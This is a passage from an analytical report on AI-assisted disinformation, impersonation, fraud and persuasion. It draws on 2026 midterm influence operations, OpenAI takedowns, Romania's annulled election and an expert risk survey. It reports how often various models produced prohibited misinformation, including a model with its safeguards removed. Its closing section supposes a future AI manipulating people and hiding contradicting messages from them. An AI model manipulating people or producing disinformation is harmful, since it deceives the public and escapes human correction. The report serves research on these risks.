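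Several covert attacks could have happened without any becoming public. If each attack had a 2% chance of being discovered and made public, there would be an 82% chance of hearing about none of ten attacks, and a 13% chance of hearing about none of 100. The 2% is invented, but at anything like that rate, the lack of known cases would be good evidence against hundreds of attacks and almost no evidence against a handful. Such attacks may still be rare, because most intruders would gain more from a quick theft, as in the office sabotage scenario.

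## Recorded operations against states

An operator can harm a state by influencing its population or by deceiving a few of the people who govern it. Changing an election result usually requires reaching millions of voters, but one false phone call to a president might put an air force on alert. Researchers know much more about operations against populations because these have to happen at least partly in public.

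### The American midterms of 2026

Spending to promote AI-generated political advertisements in the United States rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million before the election of 3 November 2026, according to CNA. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found close to 300 such advertisements by the last weekend before the vote. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the true number is higher, because its researchers rely on news reports, AI disclaimers and what they spot themselves. The count also includes real footage that campaigns enhanced with AI, so it covers much more than deepfakes.

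Two Democrats these advertisements attacked, Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and James Talarico in Texas, won their Senate races. The advertisements may still have hurt them, since a candidate can lose a point or two to an attack and still win in a year when the party wins easily. But campaign strategists thought many of the advertisements were too absurd to believe, and voters may have resented them.

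Foreign operators mostly struggled to find an audience. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. One Russian operation, which researchers call Storm-1516, did better. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how it spread two fabricated videos about a Democratic Senate candidate, whom Steinfeld, in *Russland unter Verdacht*, identifies as Talarico:

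- On 20 October, a month-old X account with few followers posted the videos, and 15 automated accounts immediately shared them.
- About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of them. They had spread the operation's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships.
- Other accounts then pushed those posts into replies to politicians and journalists.
- One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended two of the accounts and the other two large ones had deleted their posts.

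Storm-1516 probably used AI to help make the videos, since it often films actors and swaps their faces. The videos reached viewers through influencers who already had a following.

View counts can also overstate an operation's effect. Matryoshka, another Russian operation, seems to have inflated its own. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* mentions a video with 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. Nobody has shown that Storm-1516 did the same, but 857,000 views could have come from far fewer people, many of whom may not have believed what they saw.

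The monitoring company Cyabra studied six U.S. election races and judged that about one post in nine came from inauthentic accounts. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports that real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If fake accounts' posts drew the remaining 0.2%, they got, on average, dozens of times fewer views than real users' posts. The comparison is loose because the post count covers four platforms and the view count covers only X.

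Fake accounts also struggled to get engagement before current AI tools existed. According to figures in the Election Integrity Partnership's *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, 84% of the tweets from six foreign networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms had no likes. For 2024 to 2026, Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* reports that a typical Russian or Chinese fake account got one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts each year were exceptions, with tens of thousands of followers and around 20 reactions per post. AI has made it easier to fill accounts with text, but it doesn't seem to have made people read them. Renée DiResta, who studied the 2022 networks, argues in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that evidence of the effort behind a campaign doesn't show that it had an impact.

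There are several reasons to be cautious about calling the midterms safe. Researchers can't easily follow private messaging apps, and they depend on platforms for data. A lie about how to vote can mislead voters in the last few hours, before anyone corrects it. Lisa Kaplan, founder of the threat intelligence firm Alethea, thinks late operations aim to affect turnout through anger or fear, which a survey of opinions would miss. The US government has also scaled back its work against foreign influence, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes, so fewer people were looking for it.

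The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* concludes more confidently that AI disinformation still doesn't disrupt elections and that voters are "quite discerning". The first claim fits the evidence, but the second is harder to support because most voters never saw the foreign material they would have had to judge.

### Operations that used ChatGPT

AI companies can sometimes read an operation's drafts and internal reports, because the operators leave them in the chat logs. OpenAI published several such cases in 2026 and rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A Category One operation stays on one platform, and nobody outside its own accounts passes its material on. In Category Four, traditional news media carry the material. In Category Five, prominent people amplify it, and in Category Six it leads to a change of policy or a call for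 violence. The scale measures how widely a story spread, so a high rating doesn't mean that the public believed it.

| Operation | What the operators did | What they achieved | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two campaigns from China (June) | Posted comments and cartoons about data centres, tariffs and American technology | Little or no engagement | One |
| "International Burke Institute", from Russia (August) | Promoted a supposed expert community stocked with copied articles | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low Three |
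| "Bogus Bylines", from Iran (October) | Pitched articles under the names of seven invented journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Four |
| "Dark Clark", from Russia (October) | Ran a research centre with unwitting local staff; spread forgeries in Latin America | Politicians in several countries commented | Five |

The Chinese case comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the Burke Institute case comes from its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The ratings for the October cases come from Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, and the names come from Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

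Dark Clark reached its widest audience with a trick that needed little AI. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, a Polish outlet picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from the country. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors.

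Those reports are poor evidence of success. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says the operators asked the model to find incidents they had not been involved in but could take credit for. OpenAI could confirm only some of their claims and did not identify who ultimately ran the operation.

AI seems to have helped the Iranian operators more, because it gave them English good enough for real editors to publish. In both October cases, the operators reached people through an institution that already had an audience. This helped them avoid the lack of attention that makes most fake accounts fail, though the outlets that published the Iranian articles were small or medium-sized.

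OpenAI can describe only operations that use its models and that it catches. It has reported that Chinese operators' strategy favours open models run on local machines, which leave no logs with an American company. Its reports therefore probably omit the most careful operators.

Some AI models usually refuse to produce misinformation, but an operator who wanted only political falsehoods could have used several others without removing any safeguards. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), published by NATO's strategic communications centre in Latvia, measured how often eight models complied when testers tried to get prohibited content from them. For misinformation, the rate ranged from 5.75% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 74.25% for DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-5 at 17%. An open model with its safeguards deliberately removed complied 80% of the time. The gap was much wider for other harmful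 content, where that model complied 74.5% of the time and the next highest 30.5%.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also describe a week-long health disinformation campaign by a system of AI agents, which supposedly reached more than 85,000 people and led 347 of them to repeat its claims. They don't make clear whether the campaign ran on real platforms or in a simulation, so the figures can't be treated as measurements of real reach. Even if the figures are accurate, only about one person in 245 repeated the claims.

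Some AI-made political content reaches a mass audience. Prompt Media's *România, exemplul european al manipulării electorale prin platforme digitale* (2026) reports that the research group Reset Tech counted 962,000 items from 6,601 accounts, with more than four billion views in eight months. That is about 4,200 views per item. Many such accounts may be run for advertising money rather than for a state, and the total doesn't show that they all pushed people in one direction.

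### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 2,120,401 votes, or 22.94%. A poll three weeks earlier had given him 1%. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, which cancelled about 9.2 million valid votes. Romanians voted again in May 2025, without Georgescu on the ballot, and elected Nicușor Dan.

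Several findings point to an organised campaign. The hashtag with Georgescu's name had 73.2 million views on TikTok in seven days, according to a French government report cited in Observator News' *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024?*. That is roughly eight views for each of Romania's nine million or so TikTok users. The authorities say that a cryptocurrency trader, Bogdan Peșchir, spent nearly $1 million on the platform in support of Georgescu. Peșchir says he liked giving money to people on TikTok and happened to support the candidate. Georgescu declared no campaign spending, though the TikTok campaign probably cost millions of euros, according to Swissinfo's *What Romania’s election turmoil reveals about TikTok’s political influence*.

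The number of coordinated accounts is disputed. In Fakti.bg's *Romania's presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*, Dan cites a TikTok report of 27,000. But Piter.TV, a Russian outlet with an obvious slant, reports in *Администрация TikTok не нашла вмешательства РФ в выборы в Румынии* that TikTok told the European Commission it had found no evidence of a network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign. Piter.TV attributes this to a US congressional report. The two statements may concern different networks.

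There is much less public evidence about the role of AI. The court objected to the "non-transparent" use of digital technology and AI, but the documented methods are fake accounts, paid influencers, gifts and hidden funding, none of which requires AI. Nobody has published an estimate of how many views or votes came from AI. Romania is therefore a case of suspected manipulation through a platform, and it doesn't prove what AI can do to a country.

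No one has shown how many votes the campaign moved, either. Georgescu finished about 3.8 percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate, so the campaign would have had to bring him roughly 350,000 votes, about one in six of his total, to get him into the run-off. That is conceivable for a candidate who rose so fast, but Septimius Parvu of the Romanian think tank Expert Forum believes many people were voting against the governing parties. George Simion, another nationalist, won 41% in the first round of the new election, so many voters evidently did want such a candidate.

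Dan now says the legal reasons for the annulment were opaque funding, unlabelled advertising and the abuse of platforms. He considers Russian influence real but says it was not one of them. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, did not examine the facts of the case. In its report *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025), it accepts annulment only under strict conditions.

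The AI swarm scenario ends with a government postponing an election or rejecting a result. Something close to that happened in Romania, where the court annulled the election to protect the vote. The annulment may have prevented a greater harm if the campaign really had put Georgescu in the run-off, but if it had not, the state did more damage to the election than the operators did.

### Impersonated officials

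In September 2024, the office of Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. On the video call that followed, the man looked and sounded like Kuleba. But he asked politically loaded questions about the coming American election and pressed Cardin to say whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin found this out of character and ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was an impostor. The caller may have wanted information about American policy or a recording that would embarrass Cardin.

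In June and July 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, leaving voicemails for at least two of them. According to a State Department cable, the aim was probably to gain access to information or accounts. Officials called the attempts unsophisticated and unsuccessful, and did not say publicly who noticed them first. Contact through Signal was at least plausible, because senior American officials had used it to discuss air strikes on Yemen a few months before.

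Someone impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and messages to politicians and business leaders in 2025. The impostor asked one person for a list of people the president might pardon and asked another for money. Some recipients grew suspicious when the impostor asked questions about the president that Wiles would have known the answers to.

Where officials have explained how an impersonation was detected, the target noticed a strange request rather than a flaw in the face or voice. A better imitation alone would therefore not have made these attempts succeed. The operator would also need to know what the real person knows and would plausibly ask, which takes research or stolen messages. A modest request might have gone unnoticed, and impostors who were never detected would be missing from the record.

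Leaders can also fall for impostors who use no AI. In September 2023, two Russian pranksters posing as an African Union official spoke by phone with Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, who told them there was "a lot of fatigue" about the war in Ukraine. Her office's checks had failed to expose the callers. The damage was embarrassment, and Meloni's diplomatic adviser resigned after the pranksters released the recording.

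### False material in a crisis

In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days. A deepfake made from an old press briefing showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. It drew about 700,000 views, and several Indian news outlets repeated it. Scenes from video games circulated as combat footage. Indian television channels also falsely reported that the Indian navy had attacked the port of Karachi, a claim that did not depend on AI.

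No public evidence shows that any of this changed a military decision. Pakistan's commanders knew how many aircraft they had lost, and India's knew whether their navy had attacked Karachi. False stories like these can still put pressure on a government, because its public may demand revenge for an attack that never happened. On 10 May the two armies' operations chiefs agreed by telephone to stop firing, so a direct channel still worked despite the falsehoods.

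On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reached Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistani staff reportedly skipped their usual checks because the matter seemed urgent. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day. When American officials later asked Mukherjee about the call, he said he had not made it.

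Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party provokes between two others. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in 2021 that AI could make such wars easier to provoke, because a small group could now forge the evidence that starts the crisis. Several steps still separate the forgery from a war, and people can stop the process at each one.

| What has to happen | What could stop it | When that is likely to fail |
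|---|---|---|
| The false message reaches a leader or causes a public outcry | Staff verify callers; journalists and platforms correct the story | The leader uses a private phone, or staff are in a hurry |
| The leader believes it or feels forced to respond | Intelligence officers compare it with radar, satellites and other sources | The message concerns a threat or plan that no sensor can see |
| The leader orders an attack | Advisers and commanders object or ask for time | Very few people take part in the decision |
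| The other state retaliates | Hotlines and outside mediators let it ask what happened | The two sides have cut contact or distrust each other |
| The exchange grows into nuclear use | Both governments fear destruction | One side thinks it is about to lose its weapons |

AI mostly helps with the start of this chain. It can quickly produce a convincing voice or video, but it can't easily make radar stations report aircraft that aren't there. A forged threat is therefore more dangerous than a forged attack, because it can't be checked for the physical traces a real attack would leave. The 2008 caller made a threat, but one phone call to the supposed speaker refuted it.

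False material can also come from people with no strategic aim. Alliance4Europe, a group that tracks influence operations, found more than 7,300 AI-generated videos about world affairs on at least 29 YouTube channels, Prompt Media reports. Some showed invented military clashes that the countries concerned had to deny. Each denial takes little effort in peacetime, but a government that has to check dozens of clips in an hour could miss a real one.

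No publicly known AI fake has caused a state to use force. Crises that could lead a state to use force are rare, so a clean record over a few years is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster in the next one. The record does suggest that ordinary fakes, which now appear in every conflict, don't often get past the checks.

### Distrust of real evidence and real results

Even if fakes don't change any votes, they could harm a country by making people doubt genuine recordings and honest vote counts. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that this slow loss of trust is "the bigger threat" and that election results can't show it.

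Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left more people uncertain than misled, and those left uncertain reported less trust in news on social media. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the "liar's dividend", the benefit a politician gets from dismissing true evidence as fake. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, politicians won back some support by calling a written report of a scandal false. The same denial did little when people had seen a video. Both studies recorded reactions straight after the test, so they don't show how years of exposure affect a country.

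Distrust has also played a part in at least one attempted coup. At the end of 2018, after months of rumours about the health of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, his government released a video address in which he looked unnatural. Opponents suggested it was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers tried to seize power, and their leader said the address had deepened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. Later analyses found no proof that the video had been manipulated, and Bongo had in fact suffered a stroke. The suspicion apparently arose without a deepfake, though the soldiers might well have acted even if nobody had doubted the video.

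The American midterms have so far shown little sign of growing distrust. When vote scanners failed in Westchester County, posts claiming sabotage drew only a fifth of the traffic that posts about a similar failure in Arizona drew in 2024, according to The Wayfinder's *Why did election rumors lose steam in 2026?*. Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that the results raised tensions in political communities but did not lead to disruption. But the margins were large and the president said he would accept the results, so a close election could turn out differently.

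Parvu says the annulment caused a new crisis of trust in Romania, which has spread from politicians to elections themselves. This judgement is informed but not based on a measurement. First-round turnout was about 53% in both November 2024 and May 2025, and slightly higher in May, so distrust did not keep people at home. But voters can lose faith in the system and still turn out in anger.

Nobody seems to have measured how much distrust AI fakes have caused in a whole country. Surveys can track trust over time, but people's trust in elections also depends on whether their side won, and politicians who allege fraud can lower it without any fakes. A better study would follow the same people through an election, record which fakes they saw, and test whether they later rejected real recordings more often than similar people who had seen no fakes.

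## Estimates of how large the damage could be

Today's chatbots are only a few years old, so the record of AI manipulation is too short to include many disasters. Some of the worst cases from the much longer history of propaganda and deception give a rough idea of how much harm influence can do when other conditions favour it.

### What influence did before AI

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda murdered at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. The radio station RTLM encouraged its listeners to take part. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. Local courts later prosecuted more people for violence in the villages with reception. From the difference, he estimated that the broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part, roughly a tenth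 of all perpetrators. If deaths rose in proportion, which the study did not test, the broadcasts caused at least 50,000 deaths.

Militia violence also spread from villages with reception to their neighbours, and this spread seems to have mattered more than direct exposure. An experiment that treats each participant separately would not detect it.

Critics think the estimate overstates the radio's effect. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed convicted perpetrators, and most said that other men had recruited them face to face. Gordon Danning objected in 2018 that a map of radio signals shows who could have listened, not who did. The station also worked alongside officials, soldiers and militias who supplied orders and weapons. An operator with the same messages but no such organisation would probably cause far less violence.

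A study of Facebook suggests that influence can do a lot of harm without lies. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) showed 130 stories to more than 18,000 people and measured how each story changed their willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 popular links from early 2021, then accounted for how many people had seen each one.

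Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per American user. Vaccine-sceptical links that nobody had flagged lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. With roughly 230 million users, a drop of 2.28 points means more than five million fewer people intending to get vaccinated. The flagged links did more harm per view, but far fewer people saw them. One accurate headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, had about 55 million views.

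These figures describe intentions to get vaccinated, and the researchers didn't check who later did. They also assumed that a story has the same effect in a news feed as in a survey, and that the effects of many stories add up. Most of the publishers weren't trying to stop vaccination. But an operator could spread true but alarming stories on purpose, and fact-checkers would have little to flag.

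The case of "Curveball" shows how much can depend on one false source. Curveball was the code name of Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. No such laboratories existed, but Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described them to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The United States led an invasion of Iraq the following month. The war killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and almost 4,500 American soldiers. In 2011 al-Janabi told the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

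Nobody knows how much the lie contributed to the decision to invade. The US government had other reasons for going to war and other faulty intelligence, so it might well have invaded anyway. But if the lie raised the chance of war by even one percentage point, it caused more than 1,000 deaths in expectation. Better checking could have exposed it, since German officials had doubts about al-Janabi and American analysts relied on his account without being able to question him properly.

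### What 272 experts expect

The largest attempt to quantify future harm is a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts assessed 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, then revise their own. Each expert rated only risks in their own field. On manipulation, 93 claimed expertise in "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and 96 in "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale".

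For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
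| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that ran the survey, told experts to use the highest level that applied when an outcome involved several kinds of harm.

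Neither fraud nor large-scale influence was among the five risks with the highest average severity. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from each at between 5% and 10% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 22.1% included influence, the third-highest share. Manipulation is also part of a broader category, "dangerous capabilities", to which the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe without new precautions and 12% with them. That category also includes weapons development and hacking, so its rating is a poor measure of the risk from manipulation alone.

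A chance of 5% to 10% would be very high for fraud if it meant a single event costing $100 billion, but some experts seem to have added up losses from separate frauds. One wrote that AI scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", which comes to $100 billion over five years. If losses are added up this way, the probability depends mostly on which frauds count as AI fraud. At the 2025 rate, all losses reported to the FBI would pass $100 billion in five years, but losses in complaints that mention AI would reach only about $4.5 billion.

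Another expert described a single severe event in which someone uses AI to manipulate a person with privileged access to a hospital system, power grid or water supply. This expert gave severe harm a 5% chance. One expert argued that AI disinformation in the war between Russia and Ukraine had already cost lives. An expert on false information was more sceptical, pointing out that people are already poorly informed and believe much misinformation, so more of it may change less than one might think.

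The average severity score is also hard to interpret. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and weights each by its probability. A risk certain to cause substantial harm therefore scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of doing nothing or killing over a million people. The levels don't match well across kinds of harm, either. The $25.6 million fraud against Arup counts as substantial, while interference in a national election counts as minor. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent. A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level, because they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test and left a gap below it.

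There are other reasons to treat the probabilities cautiously:

- The experts study AI risks and don't have a record of accurate forecasting. In earlier research, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with such a record did.
- People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.
- Each category is broad. "Fraud" includes plagiarism and sexual imagery, and "influence" includes surveillance and censorship.
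- The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions. If these risks were independent, there would be about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, but it shows how high the individual estimates are.

Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. But the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, rather than the survey's one million, so the difference between the estimates doesn't show which group is better calibrated. The survey is better evidence that many specialists take large harms from manipulation seriously than it is of how likely those harms are.

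### Models of fraud and blackouts

The assumptions in a model of the damage can be easier to check than an expert's overall judgement, but the model still needs data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented but that systematic data on how common or severe they are remains limited.

The consulting firm Deloitte projected in 2024 that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Steady growth between those figures would put losses at about $22 billion in 2025, close to the $20.9 billion that the FBI recorded. But complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only 4.3% of the recorded losses. The close match so far therefore doesn't confirm that AI is helping to raise losses, because the total could have grown this much even if AI contributed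 little.

*How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman et al., 2020) models an attack on Greater London's electricity supply. The attacker falsely tells households that electricity will be cheaper at a time when demand is already at its peak, and enough people use their appliances at once to overload parts of the grid. The researchers surveyed more than 5,000 people about whether they would act on such a message and pass it on to friends, then simulated how it might spread. In the model, the false offer could cause blackouts across the city if the grid was already heavily loaded.

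This attack works without changing anyone's politics or loyalties. Each person makes a small, sensible decision, and the damage comes from many people making it together. AI could help by varying the messages or answering questions from doubtful customers, but the model doesn't depend on that help.

The weakest step is assuming that people will do what they say. Survey answers have overstated what people would do in other cases, such as withdrawing money from a bank. Customers may also ignore the message or check it with their supplier, and the supplier can issue a correction. Grid operators already deal with sudden surges in demand. After the 1990 World Cup semi-final between England and West Germany, British demand jumped by 2,800 megawatts as viewers got up from their televisions. There was no blackout, but operators had expected that surge, unlike one caused by such a message.

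The blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada indicates how much damage such an attack could do if it caused a large power failure. The blackout affected about 50 million people and cost an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. One later study linked it to about 90 extra deaths in New York City. A software fault and overgrown trees caused the blackout, so it doesn't indicate how likely false messages are to cause one.

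### Persuading a population

For a campaign against a population, we can combine three earlier results: the 35,000 conversations that Vector Political got from 3 million texts, the 21-point effect of one open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, and the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Together these give:

**35,000 × 0.21 × (1.9 ÷ 12.9) ≈ 1,080 lasting changes**

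Before any of the effect faded, the campaign would have changed about 7,350 answers. The calculation combines very different studies, of American voters who answered a text, volunteers who discussed an economic policy, and British participants who rated their views on a scale. The true result could easily be several times higher or lower. The estimate is more than twice the 470 lasting switches estimated earlier from American voting intentions, mainly because people change their minds more readily about a policy than about a presidential candidate.

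The calculation is most useful for comparing what would happen if each part improved:

| Assumption | Conversations | Answers changed at first | Changes that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present figures | 35,000 | 7,350 | 1,080 |
| AI is twice as persuasive | 35,000 | 14,700 | 2,170 |
| AI permanently persuades everyone it talks to | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Present AI, but everyone replies | 3,000,000 | 630,000 | 92,800 |

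Even a perfect persuader would change the minds of only 1.2% of the people it texted, because the others would never reply. Current AI would change nearly three times as many minds if everyone talked to it. Reach therefore limits this kind of campaign much more than skill in argument does.

A thousand votes can still matter, since 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 American presidential election. But an operator rarely knows in advance which state will be that close. To have a lasting effect on 1% of an electorate of 150 million, the campaign would need to send more than 4 billion texts, or about 28 to every voter. The response rate would probably collapse long before that.

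### Deceiving one target

An attack on a single target works very differently. Suppose that an operator tries to steal $6.3 billion, the amount taken from Binance, and that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds:

**$6.3 billion ÷ 10,000 = $630,000 per attempt**

The success rate is invented. At that rate, almost every attempt would gain nothing, but the average gain would be $630,000 per attempt. An operator who could afford many failures would therefore profit on average if each attempt cost less than that. If authorities froze half of the money, the average gain would still be about $315,000.

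The real success rate against Binance may have been higher. If one attack succeeded and the exchange stopped 57 others in 2026, as it says it did, the rate would be one in 58, which would raise the average to about $109 million per attempt. But that rate should not be applied to companies in general, because Binance stands out as the victim of a record theft. A general estimate would also have to include attempts against other exchanges, and nobody has published a full list of them.

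An operator is unlikely to be able to make 10,000 such attempts, because very few organisations can transfer billions of dollars within minutes, and they share warnings about attacks. Against a company that could lose $25 million, as Arup did, the same one-in-10,000 success rate would give an average of only $2,500 per attempt. An operator would need either a cheap method or a much better chance of success, and AI could help with both.

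Reach matters less here because the operator can study one employee for months and try again through a colleague. Verification limits the damage more. If the company adds a check that catches nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks, the average loss falls from $630,000 to $63,000. A second, equally effective check that uses a separate source of information would reduce it to $6,300. But if both checks rely on the same false display, as they did at Bybit, the average stays at $63,000.

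The same calculation isn't useful for a forged message that starts a war. The war could kill millions of people, but the chance of a forgery starting one might be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the historical record is far too short to tell. The Curveball case shows only that a false source can contribute to a war when the government receiving the information already has reasons to believe it.

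### Could AI become far more persuasive?

Both calculations assume either persuaders about as good as today's or a particular success rate. Some researchers have argued for years that AI could become much better at persuasion. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, imagined tools that learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which kind of person. He expected gradual progress and better defences, but gave a 5% chance that the problem would matter more than alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

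Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, described three systems that would be much more persuasive than anything available at the time:

- **A persuader** that about half of people would trust above every other source for at least a few days, even after a warning that it might lie and show them fake videos.
- **A companion** that about half of people would bond with over some months, and that would influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner.
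- **An assistant** so useful in daily life that about half of people would turn to it for advice and let it filter much of what they read.

Barnes estimated the chance that each system would become possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. The estimates were 15% for the persuader and 30% each for the companion and the assistant, though Barnes called them "very made-up numbers". Nobody has tested a system against these definitions. The closest trial is probably the small, week-long one by Gressel and colleagues.

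The argument that such systems could do great damage depends on several premises, and the evidence for them varies.

**Persuasive skill can improve a lot.** Kokotajlo thinks people never get enough practice to perfect complicated tactics, whereas an AI could practise on millions of similar targets. The most charismatic people also show that it is possible to be much more persuasive than average. Linch cites, among other evidence, a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. So even firm beliefs can change, but the AI in that study had plenty of true evidence on its side, which an operator may lack.

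Barnes argues that evolution probably left few simple tricks that work on everyone, because our ancestors often had something to gain by manipulating one another and people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly. MKUltra, the CIA's secret research into mind control during the Cold War, had little success, though Barnes thinks it may have been badly run. Recent experiments also suggest that persuasion improves slowly as models get larger. In the *Science* study, ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to the effect on opinions. If that trend continued, a thousand times as much would add about 5 points, which would be useful to a campaign but far short of mind control.

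**AI can get enough time with people to influence them.** Barnes considers this time more important than superhuman skill at persuasion. A canvasser gets a few minutes with a stranger, while a partner or friend has years, and AI companions and assistants could give an operator similar access to very many people. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Whoever controlled such a system would largely avoid the difficulty of reaching people that limits text campaigns.

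Access alone may not be enough, because the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment moved opinions by only about one point. A one-point shift among 700 million people would still be 7 million people, although the true effect could have been zero. The experiment also didn't create the close relationship that Barnes describes. We don't know whether years of trust in an AI would have a much larger effect, and this is probably the biggest gap in the evidence.

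**Developers can train AI to persuade.** Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train the model that chose persuasive replies. But their method made a small model only about three points more persuasive, and adding more conversations may help less and less.

Measuring the right thing is also hard. A developer can easily ask people what they think straight after a conversation, but those opinions mostly fade, and in the petition experiments they did not predict who would sign. Barnes anticipated both difficulties and suggested follow-up surveys. A criminal group can more simply count the money that victims send, but training on that measure could produce a system that is excellent at fraud and no better at political manipulation.

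**Defences improve more slowly.** People can learn to distrust persuasive AI, as the quiz takers did after catching one saying something false. They could also use another AI to check what they read, and competing persuaders would partly cancel each other out. However, Kokotajlo expects access to the best tools to be uneven, with large movements able to afford better data. Ignoring every argument from outside their group also makes people harder to manipulate, but it makes their mistakes harder to correct.

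**Persuasion becomes dangerous before AI poses larger threats.** An AI capable of superhuman strategy could also hack, trade and design weapons, so manipulation would be only one of its tools. This is one reason Barnes judged persuasion as a separate problem to be perhaps a tenth as serious as failures of alignment. The order matters less for estimating what manipulation could do, because an AI's other abilities would probably make its manipulation more effective. For example, a system that could break into a target's accounts would know more about the target and could hide messages that contradict its own.

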